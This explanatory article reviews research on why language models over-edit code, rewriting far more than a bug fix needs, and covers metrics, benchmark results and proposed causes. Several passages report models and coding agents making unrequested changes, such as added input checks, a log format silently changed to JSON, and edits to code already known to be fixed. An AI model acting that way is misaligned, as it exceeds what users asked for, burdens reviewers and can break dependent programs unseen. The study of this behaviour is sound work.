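# Why language models rewrite more code than an edit request requires

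## What over-editing is, how it is measured and what is said to cause it

Over-editing is a language model's tendency, when asked to change an existing program, to return a working program with many changes the user didn't ask for. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a working Python function in which the researchers planted an off-by-one bug, a boundary that is wrong by one. Changing one line repairs the function, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60. The new lines check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests, so the additions weren't needed to pass them.

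Zhu and colleagues then gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 inserted lines to 60, and newer releases did not consistently produce smaller patches than the ones they replaced. This suggests that large rewrites come from something about the models rather than the bug. The degree varies by model, though every leading model in the wider study changed more than it needed to on average. Over-editing mostly burdens reviewers, who have to read every changed line. A change to behaviour that the tests do not cover can also break something without anyone noticing.

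### What counts

Over-editing means changing more existing code than the request requires, even though the result works. Zhu and colleagues measure edit size only on repairs that pass the tests, because a patch that fails is wrong whatever its size. A large change that the user asked for is not over-editing. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of code editing, sorts edits into corrective (fixing errors), perfective (improving existing features) and adaptive (meeting new requirements). Usually only a corrective edit has an obvious small fix to compare the model's edit with, so most of the evidence on over-editing concerns bug repair rather than refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or new features.

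The target is the smallest fix that makes the program correct. For a real bug, nobody knows this fix for certain, because the developer's patch may include unnecessary changes. Researchers therefore insert the bug themselves and treat undoing their change as the smallest fix. In the 400 tasks of Zhu and colleagues, half of these fixes alter a single token (one unit of code, such as a name, an operator or a bracket), and none touches more than two lines. Models occasionally find a shorter repair, but a one-token change can hardly be made shorter.

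### Excess edit distance and edit precision

Excess edit distance compares the size of the model's change with the size of the smallest fix. It rests on Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues strip comments and formatting from each function, count the distance in tokens and divide it by the token count of the longer of the two functions. Call the result $d$. With $C$ for the buggy function, $G$ for the function after the smallest fix and $M$ for the model's version, the excess is

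$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

If the smallest fix to a 100-token function replaces one token and the model replaces 30, the model's distance is 0.30, the smallest fix has a distance of 0.01, and the excess is 0.29. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to. The distance is divided by the length of the longer function, which limits how much pure additions raise the excess. A model that fixes the one token and then appends 100 new ones doubles the function's length, but its excess is only about 0.5.

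The measure matches programmers' judgments. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where the majority had a preference, they found the patch with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The measure also flags some legitimate changes. One annotator reviewed 100 working repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. A high average excess is therefore good evidence of over-editing, though a high excess in a single patch is somewhat weaker evidence.

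Edit precision counts lines instead. It is the share of the lines a model edited that were needed to repair the bugs. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, plant one or more independent bugs in a program and score the model's answer bug by bug. For each bug, they repair all the others with the known corrections, apply the model's own edit to the one that remains, and run the tests. If the program passes, they search for the smallest part of the model's edit that still does the job. The formula is

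$$\text{edit precision} = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i \cdot \min(e_i,\; g_i + \epsilon),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of lines the model edited, $k$ is the number of bugs, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model's edit repairs bug $i$ and 0 if it does not. The smallest working part of that edit has $e_i$ lines, the smallest fix has $g_i$ lines, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, which Chai and colleagues set at two lines for single-line bugs. Suppose that a one-line bug leads a model to edit ten lines. If one of those lines does all the work, precision is 1/10. If the model chose a repair that needs three lines together, the tolerance lets all three count, and precision is 3/10. A repair that needs five lines also gets 3/10.

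The two measures can disagree. A model that fixes one token in the 100-token function and also renames a variable on nine other lines has an excess of only 0.09, but its edit precision is 0.10, which looks very poor. The measures also differ in which answers they count. Chai and colleagues average precision over all tasks, and an edit that repairs nothing scores zero however small it is. A low average therefore partly reflects missed bugs and has to be read alongside the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's code passes all the tests.

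Both measures need a known correction. For patches to real repositories, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, use code necessity, the share of a patch's code blocks whose removal makes the tests fail. They warn against treating patch size alone as over-editing, because a large patch may consist of useful tests or code the task needs. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, add the no-edit rate, which is how often a model leaves correct code unchanged when asked to fix it. The older ExcessCode measure, from Cassano and colleagues, detects code in a correct edit that the tests never run. It would probably miss much of what GPT-5.4 added in the opening example, since input checks run on every call whether or not they are needed.

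### How developers train a coding model

Developers train a coding model in stages, and each commonly proposed cause of over-editing concerns one of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code. Much of the code is finished source files, but some developers also include records of changes. StarCoder, an open coding model from 2023, learned from commits (saved changes) laid out as the old code, the programmer's message and the new code. Its successor, StarCoder2, learned from pull requests, which are proposed changes with their discussion, and from issue reports. According to *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025), such material may give a model some ability to edit before any further training.

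In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests, written by people or other models. What it learns about editing depends on the examples. A request to write a function from scratch contains no old code to preserve, and *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* points out that the usual methods for generating artificial coding examples do not emphasise editing. If the examples do include edits, the model can imitate the size of each change as well as its correctness.

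In preference training, people or model judges compare several answers to one request, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate model to predict the judges' scores. A judge may pick one of two working patches for its tidier code, fuller explanation or smaller size, but the training data records only the choice, not the reason for it.

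Reinforcement learning from tests uses test results instead of judges. The model writes a program, a computer runs the tests, and the training procedure makes passing answers more likely. One widely used procedure, GRPO, scores each sampled answer against the others sampled for the same task. When the reward depends only on whether the final program passes, the one-line repair of the off-by-one bug and the 60-line version get the same score. Zhan and colleagues describe this approach as common among leading AI labs.

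### Three proposed causes

Some people attribute over-editing to the training data, arguing that a model that has mostly seen complete programs learns to produce them, and so responds to buggy code by writing a new program. Morph, a vendor of code-editing models, reports that the developers of the code editor Cursor reasoned in 2024 that models had seen more complete files than diffs (listings of only the changed lines). But that reasoning is about output format, and a model can print a whole file after changing only one line. To explain over-editing, the claim must be that models learn to leave code unchanged only from training examples in which code is left unchanged. One could test this by adding small edits to the training data, keeping everything else the same, and measuring whether over-editing decreases.

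Another proposed explanation is that raters prefer visible improvement. A patch with new checks and helpful error messages looks like more careful work than a patch with one changed character. For this explanation to hold, raters must choose the larger of two correct fixes more often than chance, and training on their choices must make a model's later edits larger. The developers who compared patches for Zhu and colleagues favoured small ones, but they were asked about ease of review and faithfulness to the original. Raters asked to pick the better answer overall might choose differently.

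One argument is that rewarding models only for passing tests leads them to rewrite more code than necessary. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *QiMeng-PRepair* that most training for program repair pursues correctness and ignores how much of the program the model modifies. Zhan and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning from unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) is "a root cause of over-editing". But a reward that ignores edit size does not in itself favour larger edits. Edits would grow if larger rewrites happened to pass more often during training, and otherwise their size might drift in either direction. One way to test the argument is to check whether edits get larger as training on a test-only reward proceeds, but not under the same training with a reward that also depends on the edit. If the model already over-edited before this training, the reward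 can explain only the increase.

### Rival explanations

Ambiguity in the request may help explain over-editing. Zhu and colleagues lean towards this explanation and call over-editing a "task-framing mismatch", because the model behaves as if the user wanted robust code, while the researchers measure how well it recovers the original. Their standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a reader who takes "complete" literally could well add input checks. A second version included a preservation instruction, which asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. If ambiguity were the whole explanation, this instruction should remove nearly all the excess edits. That seems unlikely, since all 20 models received the same off-by-one bug in the same words and reacted very differently. Training presumably determines how a model interprets the request by default.

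Writing new code may also be easier for a model than repairing existing code. To repair a function, the model has to work out what the existing code does, find the fault and leave the rest alone. To write a new one, it needs only the task description, which repair benchmarks normally supply. Chai and colleagues call this behaviour regeneration and suspect that models do it because it is what they do best. Unlike the argument about raters, which concerns taste, this explanation concerns ability. The difference can be tested, since a model that rewrites because it cannot repair should pass fewer tests when it has to keep its edits small.

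Some of the extra code may be left over from debugging. A coding agent is a system in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and it may add print statements or temporary checks and never remove them. Goel and colleagues point out that the software around the model can clean up such leftovers, but if the model writes the extra code into the fix, the model itself has to change. Leftovers cannot explain the 60 lines in the opening example, because GPT-5.4 gave a single answer with no earlier steps. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 repair systems and traces their large patches to design choices such as repeated refinement and supplying a lot of surrounding code, which would put part of the cause in the system and not in the model.

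| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data made of whole programs | Adding small edits to the training data shrinks a model's edits | Models with plenty of edits in their training data over-edit as much as the rest |
| Raters prefer visible improvement | Raters pick the larger of two correct fixes, and edits grow during preference training | Raters are indifferent to size or prefer the smaller fix |
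| Test-only reward | Edits grow and the no-edit rate falls as training proceeds | Edit size stays flat, or grows just as much under a reward that also depends on the edit |
| Ambiguous request | A preservation instruction removes nearly all the excess | Much of the excess survives a clear instruction |
| Writing afresh is easier than repairing | The pass rate drops when the model has to keep its edits small | The pass rate holds or rises |
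| Debugging leftovers | Unneeded code dates from the steps before the fix | Unneeded code arrives with the fix itself |
| Design of the agent | The same model writes larger patches in some systems than in others | Patch size follows the model from system to system |

Several of these explanations can be true together. For instance, a vague request might leave the model to choose how much code to change, and preference training might lead it to change more. A result that supports one row is therefore not necessarily evidence against the others.

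### Three grades of support

People mean three different things when they say that something causes over-editing. The weakest claim is that the cause is plausible, meaning that the mechanism makes sense and fits what programmers observe. Every proposed cause in the table meets this standard, so plausibility does little to show which ones are real.

A stronger claim is that changing the suspected cause changes edit size. To test this, researchers vary one factor, hold the others fixed and see whether edits grow or shrink. If penalizing large edits makes a model's edits smaller, that shows training can control edit size, but not why the edits were large, since the penalty would probably have worked whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from introducing the suspected cause and seeing whether edits grow, or removing only that cause and seeing whether they shrink.

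The strongest claim is that the cause was present in the training of deployed models and accounts for a good part of the over-editing that their users see. This is much harder to establish, because companies seldom publish their full training data, their instructions to raters or their reward functions, and the controlled experiments mostly use small open models. Ke and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Zhan and colleagues used models with 4 to 27 billion. Such experiments can show what a test-only reward can do. To learn what it did to GPT-5.4, researchers would want to run the same repair tests on copies of that model from before and after each stage of its training.

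## Repair tests in which the smallest fix is known

Zhu and colleagues ran the widest comparison of models on planted bugs. They took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of practical programming tasks with tests. The median function was ten lines long. They broke each one mechanically, for example by turning "less than" into "less than or equal", shifting a list index by one or swapping True for False. They planted one bug in 232 functions and two in the other 168. Each model received the function's specification, the broken code and a plain request to fix it.

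### How much models change by default

The test covered 50 settings. A model counted as two settings if it was tested both with and without reasoning, which means working through intermediate steps before answering. The average setting passed 81.5% of the tasks with an excess edit distance of 0.195. Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning passed 92% with an excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 passed 81% with an excess of 0.30. The smallest fixes have an average distance of under 0.02. Adding that to the excess means Opus 4.7 changed roughly 9% of a function's tokens in a typical working repair and GPT-5.5 roughly 32%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the largest excess, 0.44.

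The excess varies a lot from task to task around these averages. Zhu and colleagues made five broken versions of each function, 2,000 in all, and collected repairs from five leading models. Of the 8,195 repairs that passed, about a third had no excess, about a quarter had an excess above 0.3, and only 530 reached 0.5. These models often leave working code alone, so part of the question is why they sometimes don't.

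The average excess varied with the type of bug. A Python slice, written `x[a:b]`, selects part of a list, and bugs that moved one end of a slice by one led to an average excess of 0.35, the highest of any type. Wrong list indexes and reversed sort orders were next at about 0.24, then wrong comparisons at 0.21. The slice figure probably rests on only a few different functions, since just three of the 568 bugs in the main test were of this type. Still, models repaired slice bugs 87% of the time, more often than the other types that led to large edits, so difficulty does not explain the rewriting.

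Zhu and colleagues suspect ambiguity instead. They think a wrong boundary can look like a missing safety check or generally poor data handling, which leads the model to treat correct code as suspect. They did not test this directly. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) report a compatible result in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared the model's internal activations on programs it confidently judged buggy and programs it confidently judged clean, and took the average difference as a "buggy" direction. When they steered the model away from that direction during repair, it stopped editing both correct and broken programs. A general internal signal that code is buggy therefore seems to control whether this model edits. They did not measure edit size, so it is unknown whether the signal also controls how much the model edits.

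### What the extra code does

To see what large rewrites contain, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels. Of these repairs, 64% added defensive code, such as input checks and fallbacks, and 63% rewrote the data flow, solving the task in a different way. Another label, for changes to what the function returns or to its side effects, applied to 35%, and 24% added features such as extra plot labels.

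GPT-5.5, one of five models, wrote 213 of these 530 repairs. Without them, the share with defensive code falls to 53% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 70%. This implies that GPT-5.5 added defensive code in about 81% of its large rewrites. Over-editing therefore takes a somewhat different form in different models, which suggests that it doesn't have a single cause that affects them all in the same way.

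Zhu and colleagues later labelled all 8,195 passing repairs and found some excess in 5,551. About 36% of those contain added defensive code, and only about 21% contain rewritten data flow. Models do sometimes throw the old program away and write a new one, which is how people often describe over-editing, but this is the extreme case. Repairs with a smaller excess look different, and an explanation that covers only full rewrites would miss most of the excess.

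Some of these changes do harm that the tests cannot detect. In one task, the function logged processor usage as one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the function write a single JSON array at the end. The tests passed, but any program that reads the log line by line would now fail. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a similar case with a real Java bug. The function decodes messages from a device, and the correct fix checks that at least two bytes remain before the function reads a status code. The model added six such checks across four read operations. One of them makes the function skip the device's clock reading when too few bytes are left, but it doesn't discard those bytes. The next step then reads part of the clock data as a status code, and no test covers this case.

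In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, about a sixth of the high-excess repairs were legitimate alternative fixes. Such fixes could make the ranking of models with similar scores unreliable, but they could hardly produce the fourfold gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Newer, larger and reasoning models

The results of Zhu and colleagues can be used to check whether over-editing decreases from one release to the next in several model families. The figures below are for the plain request, with reasoning off (or, for GPT-5, at its minimum).

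| Releases, oldest first | Excess edit distance | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4, 4.6 | 0.28, 0.15, 0.10 | 74%, 83%, 88% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 0.31, 0.40, 0.33, 0.30 | 74%, 74%, 77%, 81% |
| DeepSeek V3, V3.1, V3.2 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 | 80%, 80%, 78% |
| GLM 4.5, 5, 5.1 | 0.19, 0.10, 0.11 | 81%, 84%, 86% |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 0.14, 0.15 | 77%, 84% |

Anthropic's Sonnet models improved steadily and DeepSeek's models got worse. OpenAI's models ended up about where they began, after a jump with GPT-5. The results show no general trend over time, so over-editing seems to depend on what each developer did between releases.

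Reasoning makes little difference in most models. Of the 19 models tested with and without reasoning, 11 had a lower excess with it and 8 had a higher one. Qwen3 235B had the largest drop, from 0.27 to 0.18, while GPT-5.4's excess rose from 0.33 to 0.39. The averages for the two modes cover slightly different sets of passing repairs, but when Zhu and colleagues compared several models on only the tasks that both modes passed, the effect still varied by model. GPT-5.5 had the same excess in both modes, but added more branches and nesting with reasoning. If too little reasoning caused a model to over-edit, more reasoning should reduce its excess, and in many of these models it did not.

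Model size doesn't explain much either. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally passed more tasks, but the excess of their working repairs did not fall steadily, and it rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models repaired so few functions that their averages mean little. In a separate run with Qwen3-Coder, the 480-billion-parameter model had an excess of 0.22 and the 30-billion-parameter model had 0.16.

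Weak coding ability is harder to rule out. Zhu and colleagues argue that over-editing is not just a symptom of it, because some models pass many tasks and still make large edits. But the models that passed the most tasks in their test also tended to make the smallest edits. All 17 settings with a pass rate of at least 85% had an excess below 0.15, and all seven with a pass rate under 75% had an excess above 0.26. Models that code better may edit less, or models that rewrite a lot may fail more often because every unnecessary change can break something. Asking models to preserve the code slightly raised their average pass rate, which gives some support to the second explanation. A test in which strong and weak models make edits of different sizes, but pass about equally often, would help to separate the two.

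### Harder bugs and an instruction to edit minimally

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* comes close to such a test. Chai and colleagues started from programs with known correct solutions, taken from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They had three models (GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) change single lines to create bugs that a programmer might make. They kept only the bugs that the tests caught, then combined up to four in one program, at least three lines apart. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they told every model they tested to make minimal edits and not to write a new solution.

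Models that produce working programs equally often can differ greatly in how much code they change. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks with an edit precision of only 40%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass rate within half a point of that and a precision of 72%. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 79%, with a precision of 45%. Missing bugs also lowers precision, and GPT-5.1-Codex repaired fewer individual bugs than Sonnet 4.5 (72% against 81%), but that difference is too small to explain the 32-point gap in precision.

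These figures come from hard cases, which is one reason not to read the 40% as the share of useful lines in a typical bug fix by GPT-5.1-Codex. Chai and colleagues began with 7,589 programs and removed the 1,838 that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. On the full set, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 50% and Sonnet 4.5 had 78%, and the most and least precise models were the same as on the reduced set. In an early pilot with simple mechanical bugs, leading models reached at least 90% on both pass rate and precision.

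A second set of 484 programs contains bugs that span several lines, including some in files from real repositories. On this set, GPT-5.5 produced working programs 84% of the time, with a precision of 61%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 85% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 76%, both with a precision of 78%. GPT-5.5 therefore fixed more programs than Opus 4.7 but made less precise edits, which is the best evidence in these tests that weak ability is not the main cause of over-editing.

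A model might also make a large edit because it lacks information about exactly what is failing, and so changes everything that might be wrong. Chai and colleagues tested this on 500 of the programs by giving models the tests, the error messages and up to three attempts. Pass rates rose, but precision stayed flat or fell for most models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most precise system in this condition, at about 50%. When tests still failed, most of the models seem to have responded by changing more code.

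Chai and colleagues interpret all this as regeneration, but the patches they inspected only partly fit that description. Among patches that repaired every bug and passed the tests but contained extra edits, just 8% rewrote the whole function. Another 67% made the necessary fix but also changed lines that were already correct, for instance by renaming variables or reordering statements. Redundant checks accounted for 10%, a far smaller share than in the large rewrites that Zhu and colleagues labelled, perhaps because the models Chai and colleagues tested had instructions to keep their edits small.

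The inspection also shows how over-editing can lower a pass rate. Chai and colleagues looked at patches that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39% of them, the model had repaired every planted bug but broken something else, so the extra edits caused the failure. This makes it more likely that the link between pass rate and edit size in Zhu and colleagues' results exists partly because large edits cause tests to fail.

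Memorisation could also explain the extra edits. BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench are public, so a model may have seen the original solutions in training and may drift back towards them. To test this, Chai and colleagues had models rewrite the correct solutions in a different style before planting the bugs. Precision rose by about three points, whereas a strong drift should have lowered it, because the code to preserve no longer matched the remembered version.

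### Whether rewriting is the more reliable route

A model might rewrite code because that works more often than a small edit. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, examined this using real mistakes. They gathered about 3,000 submissions by seven users of Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and matched each failed submission with the version the same user later got accepted. They dropped pairs in which fewer than 60% of the lines matched, since the user had probably started over. After other checks, 567 pairs remained. The user's fix shows how little a person needed to change, though it isn't necessarily the smallest fix possible.

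They then gave OpenAI models two tasks. In one, the model had to fix the failed submission while changing as few lines as possible. In the other, it saw only the problem and wrote a solution from scratch. Combining the four groups into which they sorted the test cases gives these success rates:

| Model | Solved from scratch | Solved by fixing the submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 90% | 76% |
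| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 96% | 89% |

Every model did better without the user's code. When the user's fix was small, the models changed more than the user had. Where the user's failed and accepted versions shared at least 90% of their lines, GPT-5.1 with reasoning preserved 83% as much of the submission as the user did, and GPT-5 nano 64% as much. Where the user had changed a lot, GPT-5.1 preserved about as much as the user did.

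The comparison favours writing from scratch in two ways, which weakens it as evidence that rewriting is safer. The models had probably seen many Codeforces problems and their solutions in training, as Stoica and colleagues acknowledge. The instruction to change few lines also applied only to fixing, so a model fixing code wasn't free to switch to a better approach. The advantage of writing from scratch disappeared for the strongest model in the easiest cases, where the user's fix was smallest. There, GPT-5.1 with reasoning solved 95% by fixing and 93% from scratch. These cases are the most similar to those in which Zhu and colleagues observed over-editing.

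*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same 127 BigCodeBench tasks throughout and varied only the broken program. GPT-5.2, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model solved between 46% and 48% of the tasks from scratch. When people had planted a few small bugs in a correct solution, the same models repaired 66% to 76% of the programs. When the broken program was a failed attempt by a smaller language model, they repaired only 13% to 20%.

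Small repairs succeed far more often than rewriting when the program is nearly correct, and far less often when the draft is bad. The models evidently did not ignore the bad drafts, because ignoring them would have been enough to reach about 47%. This may be partly because the repair prompt that Choi and colleagues publish asks the model to stay reasonably close to the given code. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have a strong tendency to throw old code away.

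The difference between the two studies is probably due to how hard their tasks are. GPT-5.1 could solve nearly all of the Codeforces problems without help, so the user's code added little. In Choi and colleagues' tasks, a nearly correct program contains information that the model often could not have produced itself.

Studies of models repairing their own failed programs suggest that whether repair works better than starting over also depends on the model's ability. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared repair with sampling a new answer in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Seeing the failed program lowered the pass rate of the two smaller models by 6 to 7 percentage points but made no clear difference at 7 billion. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair becomes more advantageous as models get stronger. If models rewrote code because they were bad at repairing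 it, the strongest ones should have the least reason to rewrite it, but GPT-5.5 still does.

Some evidence suggests that small edits are risky for small models. Wang-Lin and colleagues repeatedly asked two models to find and fix bugs in C++ contest programs, some of which were already correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct program in 17% of turns when it could return a whole new file, and in 29% when it had to replace one passage at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the figures were 10% and 42%. The comparison is not quite even, because the one-passage prompt told the model to fix the single most important bug, which may have made it more likely to treat correct code as buggy. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can often write a given program correctly in only one way, and makes mistakes when it has to work within someone else's version. They did not test this idea, but it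 would explain why models alter correct lines that have nothing to do with the bug. It also fits the small rise in precision that Chai and colleagues saw after models had rewritten the solutions, since the code was then closer to what a model would write.

Stoica and colleagues also put more pressure on models to keep their edits small, using longer instructions that an automatic procedure had tuned to preserve as much code as possible. With these instructions, GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the original code, but its success rate fell from 89% to 84%. One would expect a drop if models rewrite code because they are bad at repairing it, but the instructions had been tuned on GPT-5 nano and may have suited GPT-5.1 badly. The single sentence that Zhu and colleagues added raised pass rates. Strong pressure to preserve code may well lower success rates on difficult bugs, but there is no sign that models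 need to rewrite extra code to fix simple planted ones.

The reliability of rewriting is a weak explanation for over-editing in nearly correct code, where small repairs usually work best. It could still matter indirectly, because a model that is often given bad drafts in training might learn that large changes work better, and then make them even in programs that need one changed token. None of these studies followed a model through training, so this is a guess. It could be tested by checking, task by task, whether models rewrite most where they do better from scratch than by repairing.

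### Why a ranking of models does not identify a cause

The comparisons of reasoning and size are the most controlled ones here, because switching reasoning on or off usually leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and models within a family such as Qwen2.5-Coder share much of their training. Both had little effect. Reasoning never changed a model's average excess by more than 0.09, whereas the averages without reasoning range from 0.07 to 0.40. Most of the variation must therefore come from other differences between the models.

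Those differences in training are mostly secret. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 on more examples of small edits than OpenAI used for GPT-5.5, told its raters to prefer short patches, or penalised large ones during reinforcement learning. Any of these would produce the same ranking. Comparing releases from one developer doesn't help much, because a new release usually changes the data, the raters' instructions and the rewards at once. DeepSeek's excess editing rose from V3 to V3.2, which shows that something in its training made over-editing worse, but the repair tests can't show which change was responsible.

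## Experiments that change only the instruction or the code supplied

Researchers can rule out differences between models as an explanation by using the same model throughout and changing only the wording of the request or the code to edit. If adding a few words to the request makes the model's edits smaller, the model was already able to make smaller edits but did not do so by default.

### Asking models to preserve the code

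Zhu and colleagues ran their 400 repair tasks twice in each of the 50 settings, once with the plain request and once with a single clause added as the preservation instruction. With the instruction, the mean excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them.

The instruction removed about a third of the excess, so ambiguity in the request explains part of the over-editing. Models still differed widely with the instruction, with average excess ranging from 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 0.30 for a version of Qwen3 235B. GPT-5.5 without reasoning improved to 0.16, more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without the instruction.

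Reasoning seems to help a little when the prompt includes the preservation instruction, although it made almost no difference under the plain request. Across the 19 models that Zhu and colleagues tested in both modes, the average excess under the instruction was 0.11 with reasoning and 0.12 without. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.4, where the instruction reduced the excess from 0.39 to 0.23 with reasoning, but only from 0.33 to 0.29 without.

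One could object that the added clause is mild and that the request still says "complete". Zhu and colleagues tried three other instructions, but only on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model:

| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Excess edit distance | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
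| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The three-line budget removed about 80% of Qwen3-14B's excess without lowering the pass rate below that of the plain request. The prediction that a clear instruction removes nearly all the excess is therefore close to true for this model. However, no smallest fix in this test touches more than two lines, so the three-line limit is also a hint that the bug is small, which a real user often doesn't know. The request for the smallest possible patch sets no line limit and did nearly as well.

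Zhu and colleagues did not test these stronger instructions on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5, which over-edit far more, so the one-third drop in over-editing across the 50 settings is probably a low estimate of how much wording can reduce it. Testing the instructions on those two models would be very useful.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues conclude that instructions to edit minimally are "necessary but insufficient". All nine models in the main test had such an instruction, and none had an edit precision above 72%. When the models were allowed to debug 500 of the programs freely, precision fell sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, GPT-5.1-Codex did not reach 20%, and the best models stayed under 60%.

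Some of the fall may come from the scoring, which can miss a correct repair when the model has restructured the surrounding code. The two studies agree more than they seem to, since in both an instruction removes much, but far from all, of the over-editing. The 72% is also less severe than it sounds, because adding one unneeded line to a one-line fix halves the precision.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two most precise models when it had the instruction, so how precisely a model edits on request is a poor predictor of how precisely it edits by default.

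Luo and colleagues are more pessimistic about instructions, at least in real repositories. They sorted 28 repair systems by whether their prompts ask for small patches, and compared each successful patch with the developer's. On average, systems with an explicit request changed 209% more lines than the developers, those with no request changed 191% more, and those with only indirect guidance changed 50% more.

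This is weak evidence about instructions. The systems use different models and tools and run different numbers of repair rounds, and Luo and colleagues treat the result as an association. They did not test the same system with and without the instruction. People may also be more likely to write such an instruction when their system produces large patches, which would hide any benefit. Some of the extra lines are test files or scripts that reproduce the bug, which a request for a small fix may not affect.

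In another experiment by Luo and colleagues, prompting worked well at reducing patch size. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the finished patches from four systems, along with the issue and the relevant code, and prompted it to refine them. The patches had 242% more changed lines than the developers' before refinement and about 18% more afterward. However, fewer patches were correct after refinement. Each system had originally solved between 254 and 359 tasks, and it lost between 29 and 44 of them.

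A smaller model that Luo and colleagues trained for the job shortened the patches further, yet the number of solved tasks stayed about the same for three systems and rose by 24 for the fourth. Most of the removed code was therefore unnecessary, and the loss with Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably came from mistakes it made while shortening.

These studies may not measure the same thing. An instruction to preserve existing code has a clear effect when the model gives one answer about one short function, where almost every line is code to preserve. In a repository, the model reads a much longer prompt, works over many steps and often has to decide for itself how far the fix should reach.

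 The smallest fix is also less certain there, so an attempt to keep the patch small can leave out something the fix needs.

### When nothing needs fixing

If the code is already correct, any change to it is more than the task requires. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built FixedBench from 200 real GitHub issues. In each task, the agent receives a bug report, but the repository already contains the developer's fix. Any change other than adding tests or comments counts as a failure. Five models, each running in a coding agent, made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

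Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the wording for two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code unchanged.

| Request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| "Please edit the codebase" to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

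Telling the agents to check for the bug helped only when they were also given permission to do nothing. GPT-5.4 labelled what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. By its count, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone at similar rates under the last two requests (79.5% and 81.0%), but then acted differently. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour depends on what it treats as success.

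That conclusion fits the comparison between those two requests better than it fits the bug report alone. With only the report, Sonnet made unneeded changes in 70 tasks. In about 18 of these, it edited anyway after writing that the bug was already fixed. In the rest, it apparently never established this, so most of its unneeded edits began with a failure to check.

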